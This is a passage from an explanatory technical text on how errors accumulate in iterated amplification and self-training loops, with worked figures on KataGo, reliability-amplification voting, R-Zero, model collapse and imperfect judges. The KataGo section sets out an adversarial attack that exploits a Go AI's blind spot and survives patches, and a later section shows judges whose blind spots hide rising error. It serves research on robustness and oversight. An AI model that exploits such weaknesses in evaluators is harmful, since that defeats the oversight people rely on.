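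The researchers trained an adversary by having it play thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, and it had access to the network's outputs but not its parameters. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

The first adversary beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games, using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

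They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a very different adversary. In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. This adversary lured KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It beat the ordinary KataGo as well:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
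|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness in it. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

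People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several other top programs in the same way.

### Why search didn't repair the mistake

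For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. It often changed this estimate only one move before the capture. Search can overturn a bad first choice, as it did in the Hex example, but only if the better move leads to better results in the simulations. KataGo's search also relies on the network to evaluate the positions where its simulations stop.

In a version of the example with moves A and B, B would save the ring and A would lose it. If the simulations stop before the capture, the network gives both moves a 99% chance of winning. Only the network's initial preference then separates their scores, so A gets about 9,000 simulations and B about 1,000. The training target becomes 90% for A and 10% for B, the same probabilities the network gave them before the search, so another round of search and training would not correct the mistake.

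More simulations of the same kind don't help much, just as asking again didn't help the agent that failed on every 63-move question. If the network misjudges every position that contains the ring, the average of 4,096 estimates is as wrong as a single one. Extra simulations help when they reach the capture, which may be why the adversary won less often against very deep searches.

Discounting doesn't help in Go either, because only the final result counts and a win is worth the same after 100 moves as after 300. In effect γ is 1, so γ^h is 1 at any depth and the bound 2γε/(1 − γ)² becomes infinite. Scherrer derived a separate bound that can apply to undiscounted problems such as Tetris. In Go, a deeper search removes an evaluation error only when it reaches the end of the game or a position that the network judges correctly.

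KataGo could still have learned about rings from the final score, because it also trains on who wins. But in self-play, both sides use the same network. If that network fails to recognize that a ring is in danger, neither side is likely to attack it, and few games expose the error. An outside objective, such as the game result, corrects only the mistakes that affect the games the program plays.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

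In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though the network searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. The adversary still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

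In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, with more training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some people had suspected that the old design couldn't follow a large group all the way around.

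| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
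| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Of these, the nine rounds most closely resemble iterated amplification with a checker that looks for mistakes. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time when it used a moderate amount of search, and it could still beat earlier ones. But the next attacker usually found another version of the ring, with a different size or different stones inside. Human players find these versions equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to handle each one without learning the general rule.

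The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker beat the nine-round version 81% of the time at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, and more training no longer helped it. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that the program can train against many more of them, or training against a varied group of opponents instead of copies of itself.

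The vision transformer also lost, so the old network design wasn't the only cause of the vulnerability. The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. These results cover networks up to May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable later versions are.

### What the loop loses without a final score

Several of the guarantees above depend on rewards, which iterated amplification lacks. The bound on the eventual loss depends on ε, the distance between an estimated value and the true value, and rewards define the true value. Without rewards, developers can measure only how closely the agent matches the amplified system's judgement, and they cannot use the bound to assess how good a transit plan is.

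The multiplier γ also comes from the way rewards are discounted. Amplification has no built-in multiplier below 1, so L depends on how many of the agent's mistakes H catches.

There is also a proof that an exact improvement step in policy iteration never makes the policy worse, whereas Christiano and colleagues have to assume that amplification improves on a single agent.

Finally, a game's score lets people prove that a program is wrong. Developers can have a new network play the old one to see whether a round helped. The adversary's wins showed that KataGo misjudged rings, even though KataGo had put its chance of winning above 99%. A transit plan has no such score, so someone who finds a similar flaw in one can't prove it this way.

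## Correcting errors by comparing several copies

Even without a final score, H can ask several copies of the agent the same question and compare their replies. Engineers have long made unreliable computers more dependable in this way, by running a calculation three times and keeping the answer that at least two runs agree on. If each run fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the three fail about 0.03% of the time.

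In October 2016, Christiano proposed a version of this for AI agents and called it *reliability amplification*. He distinguished it from *capability amplification*, the ordinary amplification step, which tends to make failures more common. Reliability amplification would bring the failure rate back down before the next round.

### Three agents and a vote

Christiano calls an agent *ε-close to a benign policy* if its policy is within a total variation distance of ε from some well-behaved policy. You can think of such an agent as well-behaved with probability 1 − ε and working against you with probability ε.

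H draws three agents from the lottery. They discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. H then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If ε = 1%, two or three of the agents are bad in about 0.03% of draws, and H can do little about those. Exactly one is bad in about 2.9% of draws. If H ignored the votes and picked at random, the bad proposal would win in a third of these draws, and the total failure rate would still be about 1%. If the two good agents always recognise the bad proposal, the failure rate falls to about 0.03%. If they do somewhat better than chance, so that the bad proposal wins one time in six, it is about 0.5%.

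In the best case, a vote reduces the failure rate from ε to about 3ε². Christiano thought a constant-factor reduction was more likely, because good agents will sometimes fail to agree or to spot a bad proposal.

### Where agents differ from computers

Comparing copies is harder with agents than with computers, because good agents may propose different transit plans, while working computers all give the same sum. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 100 answers, 99 of them good. If the good copies can't agree on anything, H can't tell their answers from the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

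Correcting errors by comparing copies is harder when plans have several steps. Suppose three agents propose different first steps from different plans. Once H takes one of those steps, only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue, so if that agent later fails, the others can't take over. Christiano answers that the agents would need to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

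A vote on one proposal at a time avoids the need for matching answers. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had one model write an answer and six others vote on whether it was acceptable. If too few approved, the first model wrote a new answer. They tried this on two tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models. In one, a user pressed the model to accept a wrong answer to a maths problem, and voting cut the failure rate from 62% to 15.6%. In the other, a user tried to get a password out of a customer service bot, and the rate fell from 22% to 3.2%. (The paper puts the threshold at four approvals out of six, but its predictions match a threshold of three.)

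Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as developers spend more on checking, provided that some good answer is more likely to win approval than any bad one. If each checker instead approves a certain bad answer 80% of the time and the best good answer 75% of the time, any threshold that lets the good answer through will let the bad one through more often, however many checkers vote. Even when the condition holds, bad answers that checkers tend to approve raise the cost of reducing failures. On the maths problem, the estimated cost of a tenfold reduction was about 4 times that of one unchecked answer when the calculation treated all bad answers alike, and about 10 times when it allowed for differences between answers.

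Christiano's second worry was that the agents might differ in ability. With ε = 1%, a panel of three has almost a 3% chance of including a bad agent. If that agent is much more capable than the other two, it may persuade them, or use its vote to pick whichever of their proposals has a flaw they can't see. A vote could then be more likely to fail than a single agent. Copies of one network have roughly equal abilities, so this is less of a concern in iterated amplification.

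If each agent has a fixed amount of time, voting also leaves it less for its own proposal, because it has to discuss and judge the others. The panel may therefore be more reliable but less capable than one agent working alone.

### Balancing capability and reliability

This cost matters because the two kinds of amplification pull in opposite directions. Suppose one step of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the agent's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′. One step of reliability amplification takes away Δ and divides the failure rate by R. By alternating them, developers can increase ability without letting failures grow if

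Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

Cancelling the failures from one capability step takes log R′/log R reliability steps, or about 3.3 if R′ is 10 and R is 2. If the capability step adds 10 units of ability and the vote in each reliability step removes 2, the net gain is about 3.4 units per cycle. If each vote removes 4 units, each cycle has a net loss of about 3.3.

The condition is easy to meet if voting reduces ε to 3ε², because R is then 1/(3ε), which grows as failures become rarer. A vote divides the failure rate by 33 at ε = 1% and by 333 at ε = 0.1%. Suppose recovering the ability lost in one vote takes three capability steps, each of which multiplies the failure rate by 10. One full cycle then turns ε into 3,000ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below 0.033%.

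Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet the condition. He noted that the failure rate can't fall below limits set by the human and the training method. In iterated amplification, the distillation gap δ is one such limit.

### The voting recurrence

The box problem can show how voting and distillation interact. H again needs two subanswers for each question, but now asks three copies of the agent for each one and takes the majority. Let e be the chance that a single copy is wrong, and suppose that the copies err independently. Two copies can be wrong in three ways, each with probability e²(1 − e), and all three are wrong with probability e³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability at most

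3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

It is "at most" because two wrong copies may name different boxes, in which case H sees that there is no majority and can ask again. With two subquestions and a distillation gap of δ,

e_(n+1) ≤ 2(3e_n² − 2e_n³) + δ

In the earlier formula, amplification multiplied the agent's error by a constant L. Here the factor depends on each copy's error rate, e, and is about 6e when e is small. The factor is about 0.06 when e is 1%, but it exceeds 1 when e is above about 19%.

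With δ = 1%, the bound settles near 1.1% if the error starts below about 18%, and grows without limit if it starts higher:

| Round | Start at 15% | Start at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 25.4% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 1.9% | over 100% |
| 6 | 1.2% | over 100% |

Training that begins with single slips starts well below this tipping point, because H reads the slips correctly. With voting, the bound after six rounds is 1.1% instead of 63%, and H makes six calls per question instead of two. But a single distillation with a gap of 18% would push the error over the tipping point.

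If the gap is above about 4.4% in every round, the bound grows from any starting point, though it can appear to level off before it rises sharply. With δ = 5% and an agent that starts without errors, the bound is 8.7% in round five, 9.3% in round six and 9.9% in round seven, but it passes 30% in round sixteen and 100% in round eighteen.

Asking five copies instead of three raises the tipping point for δ = 1% from about 18% to about 28%, and the largest tolerable gap from 4.4% to 9.7%. No number of copies can raise the tipping point above 50%, because above that error rate the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single copy.

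### When copies make the same mistake

All these figures hold only if the copies make errors independently, but in iterated amplification the copies are the same network. Their replies differ only because the network samples its words partly at random. If an agent always outputs the most likely word, its three copies will give the same reply, so voting changes nothing. Voting also can't help the agent that fails on every 63-move question, because every copy of it fails too.

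Suppose that all copies share a fraction c of the agent's mistakes and make the rest independently. Voting removes most of the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones. With three copies, two subquestions and δ = 1%:

| Share of mistakes common to all copies | Where the bound settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 35% or more | It keeps growing |

More copies help up to a point. With an unlimited number, the bound can settle at δ/(1 − 2c), which is 3.3% when c is 35%. But if the copies share half or more of their mistakes, amplification doubles at least half of the error, so L is at least 1 and adding copies can't stop the growth.

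Training on the results of a vote can also turn mistakes that only some copies make into mistakes that nearly all of them make. Suppose the agent is always right on half of the questions and wrong 60% of the time on the other half, for an average error of 30%. A vote among three copies is wrong 64.8% of the time on the harder half. If the next agent has that same error rate and developers repeat the process, the error on those questions rises to 72%, then 80%, and passes 99% in the sixth round. The average error ends up at about 50%. If the agent had instead been wrong 30% of the time on every question, the same process would have removed nearly all of its mistakes.

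Christiano's lottery doesn't have this problem, because each agent in it is either good or bad on every question. That assumption may fit a failure of intention that affects everything an agent does, but mistakes in arithmetic or planning usually depend on the question. H can still correct some of these mistakes by asking the question in a different way. In the boxes example, H could split an eight-move question into four moves and four for one copy, and into three and five for another. The two methods rely on different subanswers, so they are less likely to fail together.

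### SECToR

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) tested an early version of this loop on addition. They called it SECToR (Self-Education via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning). They first trained a 582-million-parameter language model on correct sums of up to six digits. The model learned to answer directly and to do one step of column addition, adding the last digits and restating the problem with one digit fewer. From then on, it produced all of its own training data.

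Zhang and Parkes had a model label a longer sum by shortening it several times and, after each step, guessing the rest of the answer directly. The most common result became the label, and the next version of the model learned to give that answer without the intermediate steps. They also had the model solve equivalent versions of a question and discarded the answers unless most of them agreed.

In 22 rounds of self-training, the model learned to add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98% accuracy. A smaller model that started with correct sums of up to eight digits reached 24 digits. Zhang and Parkes coined the term *error avalanching* for the collapse that occurs without such checks, and noted that earlier attempts at self-training had stalled within a few rounds. Their checks delayed the collapse, but accumulated errors eventually ended the training.

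The votes in SECToR weren't fully independent, because every guess about a sum began with the same first shortening step. If the model added the last digits wrongly in that step, all of its guesses had the same wrong last digit. Rephrasing the question could expose such a mistake, unless the model repeated it in the new version.

### Five models that label each other's data

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* used separately trained models, which are less likely to make the same mistakes. The researchers mostly used small networks of 14 million parameters. A model first learned from millions of correct examples. In each later round, it answered slightly harder problems, and the next version trained on those answers and all the earlier data. This was direct self-training, with no overseer to split the problems.

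| Task | Correct examples up to | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | Near perfect up to 100 digits | None needed |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | Near perfect to more than 120 | None needed |
| Addition, first digit first | 10 digits | Collapsed after a few rounds | Over 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 by 6 digits after seven rounds | Near perfect up to 9 by 9 digits |
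| Shortest path through a maze | 9 steps | Collapsed | Up to 30 steps |

Addition is easier when the last digit is written first, because each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry. If the first digit is written first, it may depend on carries from every later position. The researchers tested this separately on sums with long chains of carries, which rarely occur in random examples. After ten rounds, the model that wrote the last digit first was almost always right. The model that wrote the first digit first was right only 80% of the time when there were 20 carries in a row.

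For multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four gave it. Before any self-training, the models averaged 31% accuracy on products of a five-digit and a six-digit number. Of the answers that passed the vote, 93.3% were correct, but this figure excludes the problems that the researchers discarded because too few models agreed.

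The remaining 6.7% shows that the models still shared some mistakes. Each answer included the intermediate steps and a product of about eleven digits, so four models with unrelated errors would almost never have written the same wrong answer. Most of the wrong answers that passed the vote were too short, often because they left out a step. A second filter discarded answers much shorter than the longest in their batch, which could catch these mistakes even when the models agreed. With both filters, accuracy was near perfect up to nine by nine digits after 31 rounds. A faster schedule reached ten by ten in 19 rounds, but the researchers used correct answers to choose its steps, and developers would not normally have those answers.

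Further tests support the idea that voting helps because the models differ. Voting worked less well on harder problems when all five models trained on the same model-generated data than when each had its own data. A single model did even worse with five times as much unfiltered data than with the original amount. Starting all five models from the same correct examples made little difference, perhaps because there were so many examples and the models still developed differently.

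In the maze task, the researchers compared voting with a program that checked the path. Checking that every move was possible helped much more than checking only that the path ended in the right place. Voting that required all three models to agree did about as well as the program. The mazes had no loops, so each had only one correct path and good answers always matched, which is rarely true of transit plans.

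### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

The researchers put wrong labels into the data for last-digit-first addition after round 5 or round 20, then continued for five more rounds. Accuracy crashed at a higher level of wrong labels when they were added after round 20, perhaps because the model had learned from more examples by then.

The type of error also mattered. Dropping digits near the end of the answer or changing them by one did more harm than replacing the answer with a random number. These were also the mistakes the model tended to make on its own. In a separate test, a model still did well when up to 80% of the labels for a new length were random, but its own wrong answers did more damage than random ones at the same label accuracy. Unlike random errors, dropped digits follow a pattern that is easy to learn and carry over to longer sums.

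Label accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict whether training will collapse. It also doesn't measure how varied the examples are. When the starting model was weak, adding more problems that it had labeled itself made the next model worse, even though the total number of training examples stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a wider range of wrong examples biases the model more than repeating a few does.

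The researchers also checked whether later versions of the model corrected the wrong labels of earlier ones. They collected the 19-digit sums that the model had labelled wrongly and tested it on those sums after further rounds. Its accuracy on them fell, so the model was memorising the mistakes. In many cases it still learned to solve longer sums correctly, and it seems to have treated the wrong examples as exceptions.

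The addition experiments kept the old labels in the training data and never recomputed them, whereas in the box problem H answers old questions again in every round.

### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models write their own maths problems as well as label them. It started with two copies of the same model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger earned the highest reward for writing problems on which about half of the Solver's answers matched its most common one. The Solver answered each new problem ten times, and the most common answer became the label. Training then rewarded the Solver for giving that answer.

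The filter kept a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers matched the label. It discarded problems with eight or more matching answers as too easy. The multiplication experiments had kept the answers with the most agreement, but R-Zero trained on problems where the vote was closer, so the majority answer was less reliable.

Huang and colleagues used other language models to estimate how many labels were right. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

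| Round | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | Correct labels, judged by Gemini | Solver's average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The score before training was 42.6. The judges may be wrong too, and their estimates for round three are 14 points apart, but both found a steady decline. The Solver kept improving for three rounds even as its labels got worse, so its score gave developers little warning of the drop in round four.

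The vote also became less useful. On the first round's problems, the labels were 18 percentage points more accurate than a single answer from the best Solver tested. By the third round, the difference was 12.5 points. Harder problems may explain part of the drop. Training on majority answers could also have made the Solver's mistakes more consistent.

Results were worse when one model served as both Challenger and Solver. The accuracy of its labels fell from 63.4% in round one to 32.6% in round three, and its maths score declined from the second round onwards. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Training the two roles separately made them somewhat independent, even though both began as the same model.

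Wrong labels don't fully explain the collapse. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was improving with only 48.8% correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model only on data it generated may also make its output less varied or strengthen its biases.

### Later tests of R-Zero

Other researchers reproduced the decline in *R-Diverse* (2026). Their 4-billion-parameter version of R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and fell to 42.9 by round five, almost back to the score Huang and colleagues measured before training. A variant designed to produce more varied problems improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. The 8-billion-parameter version of R-Zero also peaked early and declined, while the variant kept improving. Training on majority labels can therefore keep improving a model for more rounds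 than it did in R-Zero, at least up to the five in this test.

Some of R-Zero's problems had no right answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) took 200 problems from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they were properly posed. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter increased the share of invalid problems in the training data. Answers can be split because a problem is hard or because it makes no sense, and the filter couldn't distinguish the two.

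The researchers then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model twice, once on the original problems and once on a repaired version of them. The two runs did about equally well at first, but the final average scores were 46.5 with the original data and 49.9 with the repaired data. In iterated amplification, H therefore has to check the subquestions as well as the replies, because agreement among three copies on where a trail ends is worthless if the trail has no starting box.

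Majority voting can also fail badly on well-posed questions. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trained models to answer questions about videos and obtained the correct labels by running code. Majority voting would have given the wrong label for 52.5% of 7,420 groups of answers. The error rate would have been only somewhat lower for the larger model (48.2%) than for the smaller one (56.8%).

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports the opposite trend from R-Zero. Its models labelled an existing set of maths problems instead of writing new ones, and the researchers selected the labels the models were least uncertain about. Over three rounds, label quality rose while the selected problems became harder. This method is closer than R-Zero's to how H moves from short trails to longer ones, because each round adds problems that the improved agent has only just learned to answer reliably.

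*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested how much noise a self-training loop can withstand when the model also proposes its own tasks. The researchers gradually made the checker that rewarded answers less reliable. Performance on tasks like those in training collapsed at 40% noise, and the average over all tests collapsed at 70%, although the checker's verdicts still carried some information at both levels. The paper cites work on fixed tasks in which a checker with up to 15% noise gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. When the model proposes its own tasks, however, bad tasks also change what it proposes next, which amplifies the noise. A strict filter on which tasks entered the training data prevented collapse with every reward the researchers tried, but no reward prevented it without the filter.

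## Retraining on one's own output with no check or an imperfect one

Without amplification, each new agent would train on the previous agent's answers. The error multiplier L would be 1, because every old mistake would enter the new training data once, and each distillation could add at most δ more error. This is the worst case, and models retrained on their own answers sometimes improve for a few rounds before they get worse.

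### Why repeated self-distillation can help at first

Developers usually train models with *regularisation*, which penalises complicated fits and so favours strong, simple patterns over weak ones. *Self-distillation* trains a new model of the same size on the old model's predictions, which applies this preference a second time.

Suppose the training data contain a true pattern of size 10 and random noise of size 3. Each model reproduces 95% of the pattern in its training data and 50% of the noise. Its error consists of the missing part of the pattern and the noise that is left, which combine by Pythagoras:

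| Round | Pattern left | Noise left | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.01 | 3.4 |

At first, retraining removes noise faster than it erases the pattern. After round two, little noise is left, and each further round only erases more of the pattern.

Mobahi and colleagues proved in 2020 that, in a class of regression models, each round of self-distillation leaves the model fewer building blocks for its answer, which first reduces overfitting and then causes underfitting. In 2024, Pareek and colleagues showed that for linear regression, several rounds can outperform one by a factor as large as the number of input variables. This may help explain why born-again networks improved over generations without outside help. To stop at the best round, though, developers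 need correct answers to test against.

### How rare cases disappear

Language models also lose information because the next model usually trains on a sample of the old model's answers instead of its full probabilities. Suppose an agent perfectly copies the amplified system that raises a warning about a certain design 0.1% of the time. If the agent then produces 1,000 answers for the next agent, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the warning. If none does, an agent that learns only from those answers will never give the warning, and neither will any later agent.

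If the warning does survive, its share in the sample may be higher or lower than before, and the next generation starts from that share. Let x_n be the chance that the warning has disappeared after n generations of 1,000 answers each. Then, to a good approximation,

x_(n+1) = e^(x_n − 1), starting from x_0 = 0

The formula assumes that each warning in the data produces, on average, one warning in the next sample. The chance that the warning is lost is 37% after one generation, 53% after two, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Larger samples delay the loss considerably. With 100,000 answers per generation, the warning is almost certain to survive ten generations but still has about a one in seven chance of disappearing within a hundred.

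*Model collapse* is the gradual loss of quality and variety in models repeatedly retrained on their own output. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) cites 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues on the effect and notes that models trained this way can lose the rare cases in their data.

### What keeping the original data does

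Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the error stays bounded if developers add each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data. To see why in a simple case, suppose each model estimates an average from its data, and every batch adds a random error with variance s.

If each batch replaces the last, the variance after n generations is n × s, where s is the variance after one generation. If developers keep every batch, the second batch is half of the data, so its error counts half as much and adds s/4 to the variance. The third adds s/9, and so on. The total never exceeds about 1.64s, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches π²/6. After ten generations, the variance is 10s if each batch replaces the last and 1.55s if developers keep them all.

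Khelifa and colleagues study a different arrangement, in which a fixed share α of each generation's training data is fresh and real. They work with diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. They measure the difference D between the model's distribution and the true one by squaring the relative error in each probability and averaging. Mixing in real data shrinks every such error by a factor of 1 − α, so it shrinks D by (1 − α)². If training then adds an error ε², the recurrence is roughly

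D_(n+1) ≈ (1 − α)² × D_n + ε²

With 10% fresh data, the multiplier is 0.81 and D settles at about 5.3ε². With 50%, the multiplier is 0.25 and D settles at about 1.3ε². An error from ten generations ago still has 12% of its original effect in the first case and about a millionth in the second.

A version of this provably holds up to constant factors if the training errors are small and their sum over all generations is finite. If the errors stay above some fixed size, D can't vanish. In a test on artificial ten-dimensional data, the model's output kept spreading out over 20 generations when 10% of the data was fresh, and remained stable when 90% was.

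Iterated amplification has no fresh correct answers to mix in for hard questions, but H can work out old answers again from answers to easier questions. For example, if a warning follows from facts about the design, H can derive it again by asking about those facts, even after an agent has lost it. H can't recover a warning that depended on information that only an earlier agent had.

Collapse can also happen without any wrong answers. If two transit plans are equally good and an agent always recommends the same one, it makes no mistakes, but it has lost half of the good answers.

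### A judge with a blind spot

Most self-training loops use a judge to decide which answers enter the training data. The judge can be a program, another model or H, the human in iterated amplification. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) defines the judge's *blind-spot rate*, β, as the share of wrong answers the judge accepts.

To save money, some companies use a system in which a cheap model answers every question and a judge either accepts the answer or has a stronger model replace it. Developers can then train the cheap model on the replacements, hoping that fewer of its answers will need to be replaced.

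Suppose the cheap model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and β is 20%. The judge detects 160 of these mistakes and accepts the other 40. Suppose also that it never rejects a right answer, that the replacements are always right, and that each round of training removes half of the detectable mistakes and none of the others:

| After round | Detectable mistakes | Undetected mistakes | True error | Error the judge measures | Undetected share of mistakes |
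|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 12% | 8% | 33% |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 8% | 4% | 50% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 6% | 2% | 67% |

The model has improved, but its error rate has fallen by a smaller proportion than the judge measured. The true error was 1.25 times the measured error at the start and is three times the measured error after three rounds. The answers users receive are no more accurate than before. The stronger model was already replacing the detectable mistakes, so 4% of those answers are wrong in every round.

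Training can also remove some mistakes that the judge misses. If it removes one undetected mistake for every ten detectable ones, the 40 undetected mistakes fall to 26. But if developers also train on the answers the judge accepts, the model is trained on the mistakes the judge missed. Suppose this makes the 40 grow by 10% a round. After three rounds there are about 53, and 5.3% of the answers users receive are wrong instead of 4%, even though the error the judge measures in the cheap model has still fallen from 16% to 2%.

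Iterated amplification trains on the answers that H accepts, so it carries this risk too. The risk is smaller if H works out each answer from scratch than if H only approves the agent's answer.

### Measuring real blind spots

Measuring β requires correct answers that the judge doesn't see, so Rajput and colleagues used maths problems with known answers. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the judges were OpenAI models.

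With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 300 grade-school problems per student, β was 12% for the smallest student and 55% for the one with 14 billion parameters. It was about the same for the three largest students. The researchers attribute the rise to stronger students making subtler mistakes. A higher β doesn't necessarily mean more undetected mistakes, since a stronger student may make fewer mistakes overall. But it does mean that a judge that worked well in an early round becomes less reliable as the agent improves.

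Stronger judges missed fewer wrong answers but cost more. On harder competition problems, β fell from 42% with GPT-4o-mini to 5% with GPT-4.1. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected about one right answer in seven. These figures are quite uncertain because they come from only 200 problems, of which the student got about 78 wrong. The 42%, for example, could plausibly be anything from 32% to 53%.

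The researchers then tried the whole loop with a 7-billion-parameter student. The judge estimated the error in the delivered answers at about 3% throughout, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. A system whose student received no further training stayed near 13%, so the loop made the student worse, and the judge's estimates didn't show this. The same thing happened with every teacher they tried, including one from the student's own family of models.

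This differs from the worked example, in which training removes detectable mistakes and leaves the rest. Rajput and colleagues never got a real student to improve, so they tested the prediction on a small artificial classification task, with 20 repetitions of eight rounds. The true error in delivered answers fell from 33% to 25% and stopped there, while the judge measured 4.6%. When training also included the accepted answers, it stopped at 30%. The prediction therefore has support from theory and simulation, but not from these language models. They ran the loop with real models on a single random seed, and the students and the main judge date from 2024, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models.

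### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A judge with access to the correct final answer can still miss errors in the reasoning. A solution might multiply 9 by 5 and get 50, then make a second mistake that cancels the first and gives the right total. Training on such a solution teaches the model both mistakes.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested how much this matters over five rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The strictest filter required the right final answer, recalculated the arithmetic it could find, and looked for numbers that contradicted earlier steps or made no sense, such as a negative count of people. Zhang also tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems that never appeared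 in training:

| Solutions kept for training | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 3 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| All with the right answer | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| All with the most common answer | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Right answer and steps that pass the checks | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

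The model scored 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500 before training. Without a filter, it improved for one round and then declined, and its solutions to the same problem became much more alike. With the strictest filter, it improved in every round. That filter rejected about a third of the solutions with right answers, so the extra accuracy came from fewer training examples than the answer check alone provided.

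The comparison with the unfiltered model is harder to interpret, because that model trained on 7,473 solutions in the first round, whereas almost 47,000 passed the answer check. The difference between the two models may partly reflect the amount of data. On MATH-500, the fall from 45.5% to 41.4% is only about 20 problems, and the rise from 45.5% to 51.2% is only about 28. Zhang gives no range over repeated training runs, and repeating a test could by itself change a score by one or two points.

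Every filter except the random and most-common-answer ones used correct answers from the dataset. Developers wouldn't have correct answers to the questions that motivate iterated amplification. They could still check individual steps, as H can when reading an agent's argument, but a step may pass a calculation check and still be irrelevant to the question.

### A plateau or accumulating error

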